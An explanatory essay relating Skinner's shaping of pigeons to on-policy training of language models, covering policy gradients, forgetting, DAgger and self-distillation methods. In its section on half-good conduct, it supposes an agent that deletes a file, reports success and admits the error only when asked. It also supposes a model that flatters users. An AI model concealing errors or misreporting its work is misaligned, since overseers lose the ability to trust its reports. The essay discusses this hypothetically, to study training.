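# Shaping a Model with Feedback on Its Own Near Misses

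## What is shaping, and how does it map onto training a language model?

Shaping builds a new behaviour out of things the learner already does. The trainer rewards the learner's closest attempts at the goal until attempts that good become common, then rewards only better ones. The psychologist B. F. Skinner worked out the modern form of the method in the 1940s, and dog trainers, teachers and therapists still use it. Developers now train language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in a way that looks similar. The model produces an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Animal trainers learned long ago that this sort of feedback can ingrain habits that nobody meant to teach. How far their findings apply to language models depends on how closely the two procedures match, and some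 parts match much better than others.

### A pigeon learns to bowl

In 1943 Skinner was trying to get pigeons to steer missiles by pecking at a projected image of the target, a project he describes in *Pigeons in a Pelican*. While waiting for a government decision, he and two graduate students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, decided to teach a pigeon to bowl. Peterson recounts in *The World's First Look at Shaping* that the bird was to swat a small wooden ball with its beak so that it rolled down a miniature alley into toy pins. Skinner worked the feeder by hand. According to the animal trainer Karen Pryor, in *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, he fed the bird when it looked at the ball, then when it touched the ball, then when it pecked harder, and very soon it was knocking the ball all over the compartment. The result "amazed us", Skinner wrote in a passage from *Cumulative Record*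 that the B. F. Skinner Foundation posted in 2022.

The amazement needs explaining, because Skinner had by then published on conditioning for years. Peterson found that in all that earlier work, the apparatus delivered the food. Skinner had written in 1937 as though he had trained rats by hand to press a lever, but he admitted some forty years later that he had only been sure it could be done. The work in the flour mill was new because a person watched the animal and changed the standard for reward from one moment to the next.

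The bowling lesson illustrates most of the vocabulary. An *operant* is a class of behaviour whose frequency depends on its consequences. Skinner's textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation edition, 2014) defines such a class by its effect. If food follows whenever a pigeon lifts its head above a certain line, then every movement that clears the line belongs to the operant. *Reinforcement* is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Skinner held that the only way to find out whether an event reinforces a behaviour is to try it and count how often the behaviour occurs. The *criterion* is the standard an attempt must meet to earn the reward at a given moment. In the flour mill, it moved from a look to a touch to a hard peck. A *near miss* is one of the learner's own attempts that falls short of the target but comes closer than usual. Touching the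 ball was a near miss at the start of the lesson and had become ordinary by the end.

Skinner's textbook gives the steps for a simpler case, teaching a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall. The trainer feeds the bird first for turning slightly towards the spot, then for any movement in its direction, then for standing closer and closer, then for moving its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. A hungry bird that knows the food tray learns this in two or three minutes, whereas a trainer who just waited for the first peck might wait hours, days or weeks. Skinner called the intermediate stages *successive approximations*. They work because each reward shifts the bird's whole range of movements, so that rare ones become common and rarer ones become more likely. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *A Brief Survey of Operant Behavior* (2014) explains the constraint behind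 the procedure, which is that a response must first occur for other reasons before it can be reinforced.

*Extinction* means both ending the reward for a behaviour that used to earn it and the decline in that behaviour that follows. In his 1951 article *How to Teach Animals*, Skinner advises a reader who has taught a dog to touch a cupboard handle to stop rewarding that trick and wait until the dog abandons it before teaching another. Shaping uses small amounts of extinction, because each time the trainer raises the criterion, some attempts that previously earned food no longer do. If the trainer withholds food for too long, the dog may stop facing the cupboard, and the trainer has to return to an easier criterion.

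A trainer can shape behavior without knowing it. In the same article, Skinner compares a busy mother to someone assigned to teach her child to be annoying. She answers the child only when it raises its voice. The child gets louder, she gets used to the new level, and then she answers only louder calls.

### How developers train a language model

Given an input, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence of tokens gives the probability of the whole output. The distribution over outputs for a given input is called the model's *policy*. Training changes the policy by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities.

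In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which is only pretrained, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which went through further training, gives the name and the dates of the presidency and stops.

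Lambert sorts that further training, which developers call post-training, into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations token by token. Preference training uses people's judgements of which of two responses is better. In its classic form, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements, then have the language model write new responses and train it towards those the reward model scores highly. Other versions skip the reward model and train directly on stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the reward model with a test, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Another method, *distillation*, trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model,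 which is usually larger or more specialised.

These methods differ in where their training outputs come from. A *rollout* is one complete output, or one sequence of actions, sampled from the policy. *On-policy* training uses rollouts from the current model, while *off-policy* training uses outputs from another model, a person or a much earlier version of the same model.

| Method | Whose text the update uses | Source of feedback | Own outputs? |
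|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Other people's, for the most part | The actual next token | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations by people or other models | The demonstrated next token | No, unless developers sample from the model first and keep its best outputs |
| Preference training | Fresh rollouts, or stored pairs | A reward model, or a record of which response the judge preferred | Yes with fresh rollouts, often not with stored pairs |
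| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Fresh rollouts | A test or checker | Yes |
| Distillation | The teacher's text, or the student's rollouts | The teacher's probability for each token | Only when the student writes the text |

Only the on-policy versions resemble what Skinner did in the flour mill. Nobody showed the pigeon a film of good bowling.

### What one reward does to the weights

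The basic rule for reinforcement learning on a policy, the policy gradient, fits on one line:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, A(x,y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

θ stands for the weights, *x* for the input, *y* for the rollout the model sampled, and π(*y* | *x*) for the probability the model gave it. The gradient term is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the rollout's log-probability fastest. The learning rate η sets the step size. The *advantage* *A* is how much better or worse the rollout scored than a baseline, often the average score of several rollouts on the same input. A positive advantage moves the weights to make the rollout more likely, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Here, a reinforcement is an update that makes a sampled output more likely.

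Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed rollout has an advantage of −0.25. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the rollout's advantage multiplies the whole sum. Every token in the correct rollout therefore gets the same credit, including those in any unnecessary steps.

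Supervised fine-tuning uses nearly the same formula, with a demonstration in place of *y* and *A* set to 1, which makes the rule imitation. When the model supplies *y* itself, the feedback can be negative, and it can only reach outputs that the model actually produces. In the simplest case, a policy has one adjustable score per possible output and uses the average reward as its baseline. The expected change in an output's score is then the learning rate times the output's advantage times its current probability, so an excellent answer that the model gives once in a million attempts gets almost no reinforcement. Skinner's constraint therefore follows from the algebra. If all four attempts at the problem fail, all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, just as a trainer who waits for a complete peck has nothing to reinforce until one occurs.

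With a fixed pass-or-fail score, this mostly does not amount to shaping, because nobody rewards approximations. Graded scores come closer, because the baseline moves as the model's average score changes. An attempt that scores 0.6 when the model averages 0.35 has an advantage of 0.25. Once the average has climbed to 0.7, the same attempt has an advantage of −0.1, so the update makes it less likely, even though the scoring rule hasn't changed. Behavioural researchers deliberately produce a comparable effect with percentile schedules, which reward an attempt only if it beats a set share of the learner's recent ones. However, a moving baseline only raises the standard for what the score already measures, whereas a person shaping a dog's behaviour by hand can add a new requirement partway through, such as turning to the right.

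### Failed attempts and half-good conduct

A model might write a proof with nine sound steps and one false one. This is a near miss because the attempt fails, but most of it would survive in a correct proof. Training with a checker that rejects invalid proofs will eventually discourage the false step, even if partial credit reinforced the whole attempt for a while.

Suppose an agent, a model that carries out a job over many steps with software tools, deletes a file by mistake, finishes the job, and reports success. When the user asks what happened to the file, it admits the error. This near miss is a partial failure of conduct. A shaping procedure would reward the agent because admitting the deletion is closer to what its developers want than denying it. But the rollout also includes the agent's silence before the user asked. Skinner's textbook explains the transfer of training by saying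 that reinforcement strengthens the elements of a response wherever they occur, so the reward could strengthen that silence too. The agent may move on to reporting errors unprompted if the developers later raise the criterion. Otherwise, they may have trained a lasting habit of admitting errors only when asked.

A program can check the proof against a clear final criterion, but a scorer judging conduct who doesn't think to ask about the file will see a job well done. It is also harder to judge how close conduct is to the target. A proof with one bad step is close to a good proof by any reasonable measure. A model that owns up when asked may be halfway to candour, or it may have fully learned a different habit, confessing when caught, and a single transcript can't show which.

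### Signs of lock-in

*Lock-in* means that a behaviour persists after its reward ends, resists later training, or spreads beyond the context in which it was rewarded. Experimenters can measure each of these, and animal researchers did so early on.

Experimenters measure persistence by stopping the reward and counting the responses that follow. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), Skinner reports on a pigeon that had worked for a long time at 900 pecks per delivery of food. With the feeder disconnected, it pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours. Resistance becomes apparent when the experimenter tries to teach something else. Skinner noted that when food comes at irregular intervals, pigeons develop a steady rate of pecking that comes to resist change to any other rate. Experimenters measure spread by testing in conditions that never carried a reward. Guttman,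 by then at Duke University, trained pigeons to peck at a light of one wavelength, 550 nanometres, and showed them other colours after the food had stopped. The birds pecked at those too, but a shift of only ten nanometres lowered the rate considerably.

Persistence alone tells us little about a behaviour in a language model, because developers normally leave the weights unchanged once the model is in use, so all its behaviours persist. A better test is to continue training without the reward and track what happens to the behaviour. The signs also don't always occur together. A verbal tic might appear in every kind of conversation and still vanish after a few hundred corrective examples. A habit confined to one narrow setting might survive a great deal of retraining because the retraining never includes that setting.

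### A rodent trainer's suggestions

A neuroscientist with twenty years' experience training rats and mice reviewed animal training methods, looking for techniques that developers might be underusing in alignment fine-tuning, the part of post-training that concerns how a language model behaves.

The first proposal is to start training early. Just-weaned rats learn arbitrary discriminations quickly and reliably, while adult rats learn them slowly and unreliably. Developers might therefore start giving feedback on a model's conduct as soon as it shows any behaviour that could be called good or bad, and repeat this throughout training as the learning rate falls. The neuroscientist speculates that young mammals learn better because their brains stay plastic while they depend on their parents. A network has no such period unless its developers create one, so even if this explanation is right, the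 evidence for the proposal has to come from experiments that vary the order of a model's training.

The trainer also marks the exact moment of the right movement with a click or a beep, so the animal can learn which of its actions earned the food even if the food takes a few seconds to arrive. Skinner warned in *How to Teach Animals* that a delay of even one second destroys much of a reward's effect. For a model, the counterpart would be feedback on the token or passage where the reasoning went right or wrong, instead of one rating for the whole response. The underlying problem, deciding which parts of an attempt deserve the reward or the penalty, is called *credit assignment*.

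Animals also get stuck after a reprimand, because they know they did something wrong but not what would have been right. So trainers show the rat which door hid the food and immediately run the same trial again. A human trainer could similarly find where a model's reasoning went wrong, choose a better continuation from those the model was already likely to produce, and give it the same prompt again. Because the better continuation comes from the model's own repertoire, this is closer to shaping than to demonstration.

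The proposal to vary the context addresses a common problem in dog training, where a dog learns to sit in class but doesn't sit anywhere else. Skinner may have run into a similar problem in 1952, when *LOOK* magazine challenged him to teach a Dalmatian named Agnes to run up a wall. He did it in twenty minutes, using stripes on the wall to judge the height of each jump. Peterson, who studied the photographs, suspects that Agnes was jumping at the stripes. A model could similarly tie good behaviour to some incidental feature of its training prompts. The remedy would be to use many kinds of prompts and settings, with feedback in some and none in others. If a behaviour generalises too far, the trainer instead presents a very similar cue that requires a different response.

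Finally, trainers keep reinforcing the rule at least occasionally, because a dog will go back to jumping on visitors if nobody reinforces the rule at home. The neuroscientist first assumed that models keep learning from each user after release, and revised the list after learning that they generally do not. The remaining suggestion is that developers continue alignment training after release, with feedback from a trusted AI monitor, human trainers or the wider community of users.

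The neuroscientist left shaping sequences off the list, grouping them with techniques that seemed either already widely used or less promising, without saying which applied to shaping. The neuroscientist disclaims expertise in AI and offered the proposals without experiments on models, so they are best read as hypotheses.

### Where animal and model part ways

Skinner had to infer the effect of food from how often a pigeon pecked, whereas a model's developer wrote the rule by which a reward changes the weights. It follows from calculus that a small enough step with a positive advantage makes the sampled output more likely, but the developer can't tell from the rule what else the step will do. The same weights produce every other output, so rewarding one answer also shifts the probability of answers that nobody sampled or scored.

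A pretrained model also starts with a vast repertoire, whereas Skinner's bird showed nothing close to pecking the spot. A model that has learned from much of the written record can already produce apologies, proofs, excuses and computer code, each with some probability. Lambert favours the view that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours already in the pretrained model, though he rejects the stronger claim that it teaches only style. When the model can already produce a behaviour, a reward selects that behaviour more than it builds a new one. This happens in animal training too. Skinner noticed that the peck itself tends to appear all at once, and Agnes belonged to a breed notorious for jumping up. The difference is one of degree, and it shrinks for long tasks, where approximations matter again. If a task takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right 97 per cent of the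 time, independently of the others, it produces a flawless rollout about once in 440 attempts.

A model does not get hungry. A pigeon that has learned to stretch its neck for food does not do so when it is full, and when the food stops coming it may turn from the key, coo and flap its wings before trying again. A model's reward is a number used in an update, so the model cannot become full. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, adds that AI systems learn from vastly more data than any person encounters, by algorithms with no known biological counterpart. Rothschild still thinks that both kinds of learner may share something more abstract, the gradual adjustment of behaviour by evaluative feedback, and leaves it to psychology and neuroscience to establish whether they do. Whether a finding about shaping applies to models is also an empirical question. An effect that depends only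 on strengthening whatever preceded a reward has a fair chance of appearing in models, but if an effect depends on appetite or frustration, models can at most show something that resembles it.

Extinction works differently in pigeons and language models. When the food stops, a pigeon keeps learning and its pecking declines without further effort by the trainer, whereas a model with fixed weights does not change. Even during training, if developers remove the reward for a behaviour and every rollout then earns the same score, all the advantages are zero and the update leaves the behaviour unchanged. To weaken it, the developers have to penalise it or make another behaviour score higher.

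## Why train on the learner's own attempts instead of correct examples?

A correct example shows what to do in a situation the expert entered, but a learner's mistakes tend to lead to situations the expert never entered. Someone who has only watched good drivers has seen a lot of driving in the middle of the lane and almost nothing about getting back to it. Researchers who train robots and vehicles by imitation worked out how much this gap hurts performance, and their argument applies to any learner whose actions affect what it faces next.

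### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error from imperfect imitation can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) then proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy.

Take a task of *T* steps, where each step costs somewhere between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let *J* be a policy's expected total cost and π\* the expert's policy. A learner trained on the expert's demonstrations picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert enters. Its cost then satisfies

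$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

A learner with an average error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps can lose as many as 100 extra points, the worst possible score. This can happen if all of the error comes from a single mistake that it is certain to make on the first step, after which it faces situations its training never covered for the rest of the task. If the errors are spread evenly and the learner never recovers from its first one, it still wastes about 37 of the 100 steps on average.

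DAgger begins with ordinary imitation. Then the learner acts, with the expert taking some of the turns in early rounds, and the expert labels every situation that comes up with the action it would have taken there. The new labels join all the earlier ones, the learner retrains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. Apart from a small remainder, and given enough rounds, the bound becomes

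$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair a mistake at the cost of a single step, *u* is 1 and the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 1. If repairs cost five steps, it is at most 5. If a mistake can't be repaired, as when a car goes off a cliff, *u* can be as large as 100 and the bound is no better than before. Training on the learner's own mistakes therefore helps most when those mistakes can be repaired. The two bounds also define ε differently. In DAgger's bound, it is the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, where 0.01 is harder to achieve than on the expert's demonstrations.

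A language model is in a similar position, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model trained on polished proofs learns how to continue a polished proof. If it makes a sign error in its own proof, it has to continue from a flawed proof, which few textbooks contain. The problem is probably milder than it is for a robot, since pretraining data includes plenty of other people's mathematical mistakes.

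DAgger differs from shaping because an expert has to name the right action every time, which Skinner could not do for a pigeon. But the argument for training on the learner's own attempts is about where the training situations come from, so it holds whether the feedback is a correction or a reward. An animal trained by shaping never has the problem, because it learns only from its own attempts.

### Learning a new task without losing old ones

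Demonstrations have another drawback for neural networks. Training on a new task can damage skills the network already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The supervised versions learned from correct answers that other models had produced. The reinforcement learning versions earned a reward only for success. For the language model, reinforcement learning used GRPO, a common algorithm whose baseline is the average score of a group of rollouts.

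Either method can change a model a little or a lot depending on its settings, so they trained dozens of models each way and compared the best trade-offs between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. They then tested the language models on unrelated tasks, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. Scores on these tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised training. The drop was sharpest when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss.

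Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that would predict the damage, and settled on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when *p* and *q* are identical, and large when outputs that are common under *p* are rare under *q*. They used the original model as *p* and the trained one as *q*, and measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task, so it can be measured without a list of the skills the model might lose.

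The clearest evidence comes from a toy network pretrained to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could succeed in many different ways. A single curve related the drop in clothing recognition accuracy to the KL divergence on digits across all the training methods, and it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation. The distance the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure. For the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71 per cent.

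A toy network trained with supervision on the correct labels closest to its existing answers forgot even less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning reduces forgetting because it tends to find a solution near the starting point, not because of anything special about reward itself.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, and a checker accepts both B and C. If developers sample many answers, throw out the As and fit the model to the rest, it will answer B 75 per cent of the time and C 25 per cent, which keeps the original three-to-one ratio between them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that always pass the checker, this kind of filtered policy is the closest to the original. Training on examples from a demonstrator who prefers C would instead teach the model to answer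 C every time. The KL divergence from the new policy to the old is 0.92 for the filtered model and 2.30 for the one that copies the demonstrator. Training on the model's own attempts can only reweight what it already does, so it rarely leads to a distant solution when a nearby one exists.

They extend this to repeated updates, which converge on the nearest perfect policy under conditions that real networks do not generally meet. The theorem also concerns minimising the divergence from the new policy to the old, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence from the old policy to the new. In the toy network, however, the two predicted forgetting almost equally well.

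Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning can also penalise wrong answers. To test whether these penalties or the use of the model's own outputs preserved old skills, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on science questions with four methods. Each method used either the model's own outputs or another model's, with or without penalties. Both methods that used the model's own outputs preserved old skills, while both that used other models' outputs damaged them. Penalising another model's wrong answers made little difference.

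### Why the attempts have to be fresh

If filtering a model's own answers keeps it close to the initial model, a developer could save a lot of computing by sampling those answers once, at the start. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. For the one-time sampling, they drew five answers per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. They measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on all the other tasks, which included two tests of safety behaviour.

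For the smallest Llama model, the falls in percentage points were:

| Source of the training answers | Trained on instructions | Trained on general knowledge | Trained on Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own correct answers, sampled once | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Correct answers from a much larger model | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| The model's own answers, fresh at each update (GRPO) | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

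On two of the three tasks, training on the model's own old answers caused slightly more forgetting than training on another model's answers. A separate test of chat ability on the 8-billion-parameter Llama shows how severe forgetting can be. The model's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6 per cent at the start. It fell to zero after supervised training on another model's solutions to the Countdown puzzle, but was 42.0 per cent after reinforcement learning on the same puzzle.

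Chen and colleagues then had the model write a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. On two Qwen models, this matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary supervised training, with little or no forgetting. As before, the model wrote the answers and a filter kept only the correct ones, so the difference was how recently the model had written them.

The small Llama model trained on its old answers to the instruction task ended up at a KL divergence of 52.4 from where it began, against 2.6 with GRPO. The simple KL account doesn't predict this. Filtered answers from the initial model are, in principle, samples from the nearest policy that always passes the checker, so training on them should move the model only a little. The algebra suggests that the problem is the age of the answers. When a model trains on answers it has just sampled, the updates towards the various answers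 cancel out on average, except for the effect of discarding the wrong ones. Once the model has changed, the old answers no longer match its current probabilities, so the updates stop cancelling. The model then keeps moving towards those particular texts whether or not that makes it more accurate.

That explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not test it, and other results complicate it. Across their models, KL divergence and forgetting had only a moderate correlation (0.52). In the general-knowledge column above, the model trained on its own old answers forgot more than the one trained on answers from another source, even though it had moved less far. They also saw little forgetting when they saved the answers models had written during reinforcement learning and used them for supervised training, although those answers were no longer fresh. Lowering the learning rate reduced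 the forgetting caused by old answers, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes.

The evidence that developers should refresh the data is stronger than the evidence for any theory of why it works. But it comes from small models, much weaker than the ones people now use every day. Operant experiments add little here, because a trainer can feed a pigeon only for something it has just done.

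### A model that marks its own work

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the learner trains on its own attempts, but the feedback contains very little information. A program that crashes because it divides by zero gets the same score as one that solves the wrong problem. DAgger gives a full correction at every step, but it needs an expert who can do the task. Self-distillation tries to get detailed corrections from the learner itself by showing it feedback it did not have during the attempt.

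Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and the model writes one that counts up to and including *n*. The feedback is "Don't include n." The same model then gets the question together with the feedback and, without writing a new answer, recomputes the probability of each token in its original attempt. Most tokens remain about as probable as before, but those responsible for including *n* become much less probable. Training then moves the probabilities the model produces without the feedback towards those it produced with the feedback.

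In this role the model is called the self-teacher. For a possible next token *v*, given the prompt *x*, the feedback *f* and the text so far, the advantage is

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the token's advantage is about −1.39. If the feedback doesn't change the probability, the advantage is zero and the update leaves the token alone. The self-teacher has more information than the student but no more skill. It has to be a slowly updated copy of the student or stay anchored to the starting model, because training with an unrestrained self-teacher eventually broke down.

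On a set of 131 recent programming-contest problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 41.2. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. It can also work when the only feedback is right or wrong, because the self-teacher can be shown a successful attempt from the same batch. With this kind of feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent on science questions and tool use, against 66.6 for GRPO. Training with SDPO also caused slightly less loss of performance on unrelated tests than training with GRPO. SDPO's advantage depends on the model being good enough to use feedback, and with a 1.5-billion-weight model it did worse than GRPO.

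Correcting a near miss is useful, but showing it to the self-teacher apparently makes training less effective. Hübotter and colleagues tried including the whole failed attempt alongside the feedback in the self-teacher's prompt. With the attempt included, 30 per cent of the self-teacher's new answers produced the same test output as the failed attempt, compared with 10 per cent when the attempt was left out. The trained model's accuracy also fell from 48.3 to 44.5 per cent, and its answers became less varied.

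Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model write a second attempt after reading a critique, then train it to produce that improved answer on its first attempt, without the critique. As a baseline for the second attempts, they use the average score of the first attempts. If they compared second attempts with each other instead, every advantage would be zero when the critique helped them all succeed, which is when there is most to learn.

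The learner was an 8-billion-weight Llama model. On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, its first attempts were initially 6 per cent accurate. GRPO raised this to 37 per cent, while learning from second attempts raised it to 80. A variant in which the model also learned to predict the critiques reached 88. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On one standard test, GRPO reached 53 per cent and the other two methods reached 55 and 57. Training with GRPO on the whole exchange, including the critique, mostly taught the model to use critiques and often did little to improve its first attempts.

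The critic in these experiments was a model with 235 billion weights, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge passed down from a stronger model. When Song and colleagues replaced its critiques with only a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, the benefit shrank. Skinner's operant work has no equivalent, because a pigeon cannot review its last swing at the ball with written feedback. The procedure is more like a coach going through a recording with an athlete.

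### When a better teacher makes the student worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that pulling a student towards a teacher that can see the feedback sometimes doesn't help, even though the teacher will usually do better than a student that can't see it. They propose DistIL as a replacement for SDPO.

Their simplest counterexample has three possible answers. The table shows the effect of one small update, with a step size of 0.1 and higher-order terms left out.

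| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after an SDPO-style step | Student after a DistIL-style step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The teacher is better on average because it gives the excellent answer more often. But the two differ most on the mediocre answer, which the student gives nine times as often as the teacher does. SDPO's objective weights each answer by the logarithm of that ratio, so the update mostly suppresses the mediocre answer, and most of the freed probability goes to the bad one. An animal trainer would recognise this as a mistake, because the mediocre answer is a near miss that still deserves some reward, and the update penalises it before any better answer has become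 common.

This claim applies to a single step. If the teacher stayed fixed and the student kept training until it matched the teacher exactly, the student would finish at 0.325, better than where it started. In self-distillation the teacher usually changes along with the student, so this improvement isn't guaranteed.

Their second proof concerns where training ends up. A student makes two choices in a row and is rewarded only if it first picks *b* from *a*, *b* and *c*. The student and teacher both start out equally likely to pick each of the three, and they disagree only about what to do after *a*. SDPO corrects each token where the disagreement appears but ignores the earlier choice that led there. The probabilities for the first choice therefore never change, and the student's average reward stays at one third. An update that also counts that disagreement against *a* makes *a* less likely,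 and the student ends up choosing *b* two fifths of the time.

The example proves that ignoring earlier choices can lead to a worse policy, but not that it usually will. The result depends on where the reward is. If the reward had gone to *a* instead, the fuller update would have lowered the average to one fifth, while SDPO would have stayed at one third. The fuller update steers the student away from places where it disagrees with the teacher, which helps only if those places are bad.

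DistIL changes both parts of the method. It weights each possible token by the teacher's probability for it, an objective called cross-entropy, and it passes later disagreement back to the earlier tokens that led to it. Under idealised conditions, a small cross-entropy step mixes a little of the teacher's policy into the student's, as in the last column of the table. If the teacher is better than the student on average, the mixture is too. The proof assumes that the step doesn't change the situations the student meets and that the network is flexible enough to move in the teacher's direction.

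In the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, DistIL averaged 76.1 per cent on science questions with Qwen3-8B after five hours of training, against 73.0 for SDPO and 71.1 for the better version of GRPO. It did not score highest in every subject with every model. On programming problems it scored 48.2 per cent, only slightly above SDPO's 46.7. A version without the correction for earlier choices did worse in the one subject where they compared the two. Their formal guarantee also contains a term for how hard it is to recover from a wrong action, the same quantity that determined whether DAgger was worth using.

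### Attempts that never happen

Training that rewards successful attempts has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. Agrawal and colleagues collected 738 hard mathematics problems, many of them chosen because a small Qwen model had failed them in all 512 attempts. A model trained on these problems with GRPO, which rewards only a correct final answer, learned nothing from them. Its scores on five standard tests were the same as before training, to the last decimal.

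Animal trainers also need a first response to build on because, with animals as with models, the consequence acts on behaviour that has already happened. But Skinner could reward his pigeon for a slight turn towards the spot, while a checker that accepts only finished solutions gives a model no reward for partial progress.

Detailed feedback can help a model learn before any of its attempts succeed. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine programming problems so hard that 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B had less than a 3 per cent chance of including a correct one. After each batch of attempts, they updated the model's weights with SDPO, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. The model found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 42 per cent for plain repeated sampling and 36 per cent for a long conversation in which the model could read its past feedback. With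 SDPO, it also solved one problem, on the 321st attempt, that neither alternative solved. The self-teacher could initially solve hardly any of the problems even when it saw the feedback, so the method was not just copying answers from the feedback. Each error message slightly improved the next attempts, even while all of them were still failing.

Developers can also use outside help. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the self-teacher written solutions to their hard problems, DistIL raised the smaller of their two models from 50.3 to 55.3 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition. Ordinary supervised training lowered its score to 43.1. The knowledge came from the written solutions, but with DistIL the student still practised on its own attempts, which seems to be why the solutions helped rather than harmed it.

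Even when a model starts learning, a target far from anything it already does can make it forget old knowledge. Chen and colleagues simulated training with simple bell curves, one standing for old knowledge and another for the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old curve unchanged as long as the model already had some behaviour fairly near the new target. As they moved the target further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as well.

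### Faults that survive training

The same mathematics implies a drawback of staying close to the starting model, which is that the nearest policy that always passes the checker keeps every habit the checker doesn't test for, at the same rate as before. Suppose a model flatters the user in a fifth of its answers to arithmetic questions, equally often whether the sum is right or wrong. If developers keep only the answers with correct sums and train the model on those, a fifth of the training answers will still contain flattery.

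The experiments on forgetting measured the loss of skills that people wanted to keep, but nobody checked whether unwanted habits survived too. Some indirect evidence suggests that they would. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations of Wikipedia passages before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and models trained on demonstrations scored 0.56. If training leaves so much of the network unchanged, there is no obvious reason it would preserve useful habits but not bad ones. Training on demonstrations that contain no flattery might remove more of a model's flattery, but it could also remove some of its other skills.

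## How close must an attempt be to earn reward, and when should the standard rise?

Rewarding near misses can get training started on problems that the model always fails, but developers then have to decide how close an attempt must come and when to raise the standard. The learner earns no reward if the standard is too high, and it may settle for near misses if the standard stays low for too long. Animal researchers have a formula for adjusting the standard, and the usual way of training language models on their own rollouts contains a similar rule with some odd side effects.

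### A formula for the criterion

Skinner judged by eye when a bird was ready for a harder requirement, so two trainers could shape the same bird quite differently. A *percentile schedule* replaces that judgement with a calculation. The experimenter ranks the learner's last *m* attempts from worst to best and rewards the next attempt only if it beats the one in position *k*, where

$$k=(m+1)(1-w)$$

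and *w* is the share of attempts that the experimenter intends to reward.

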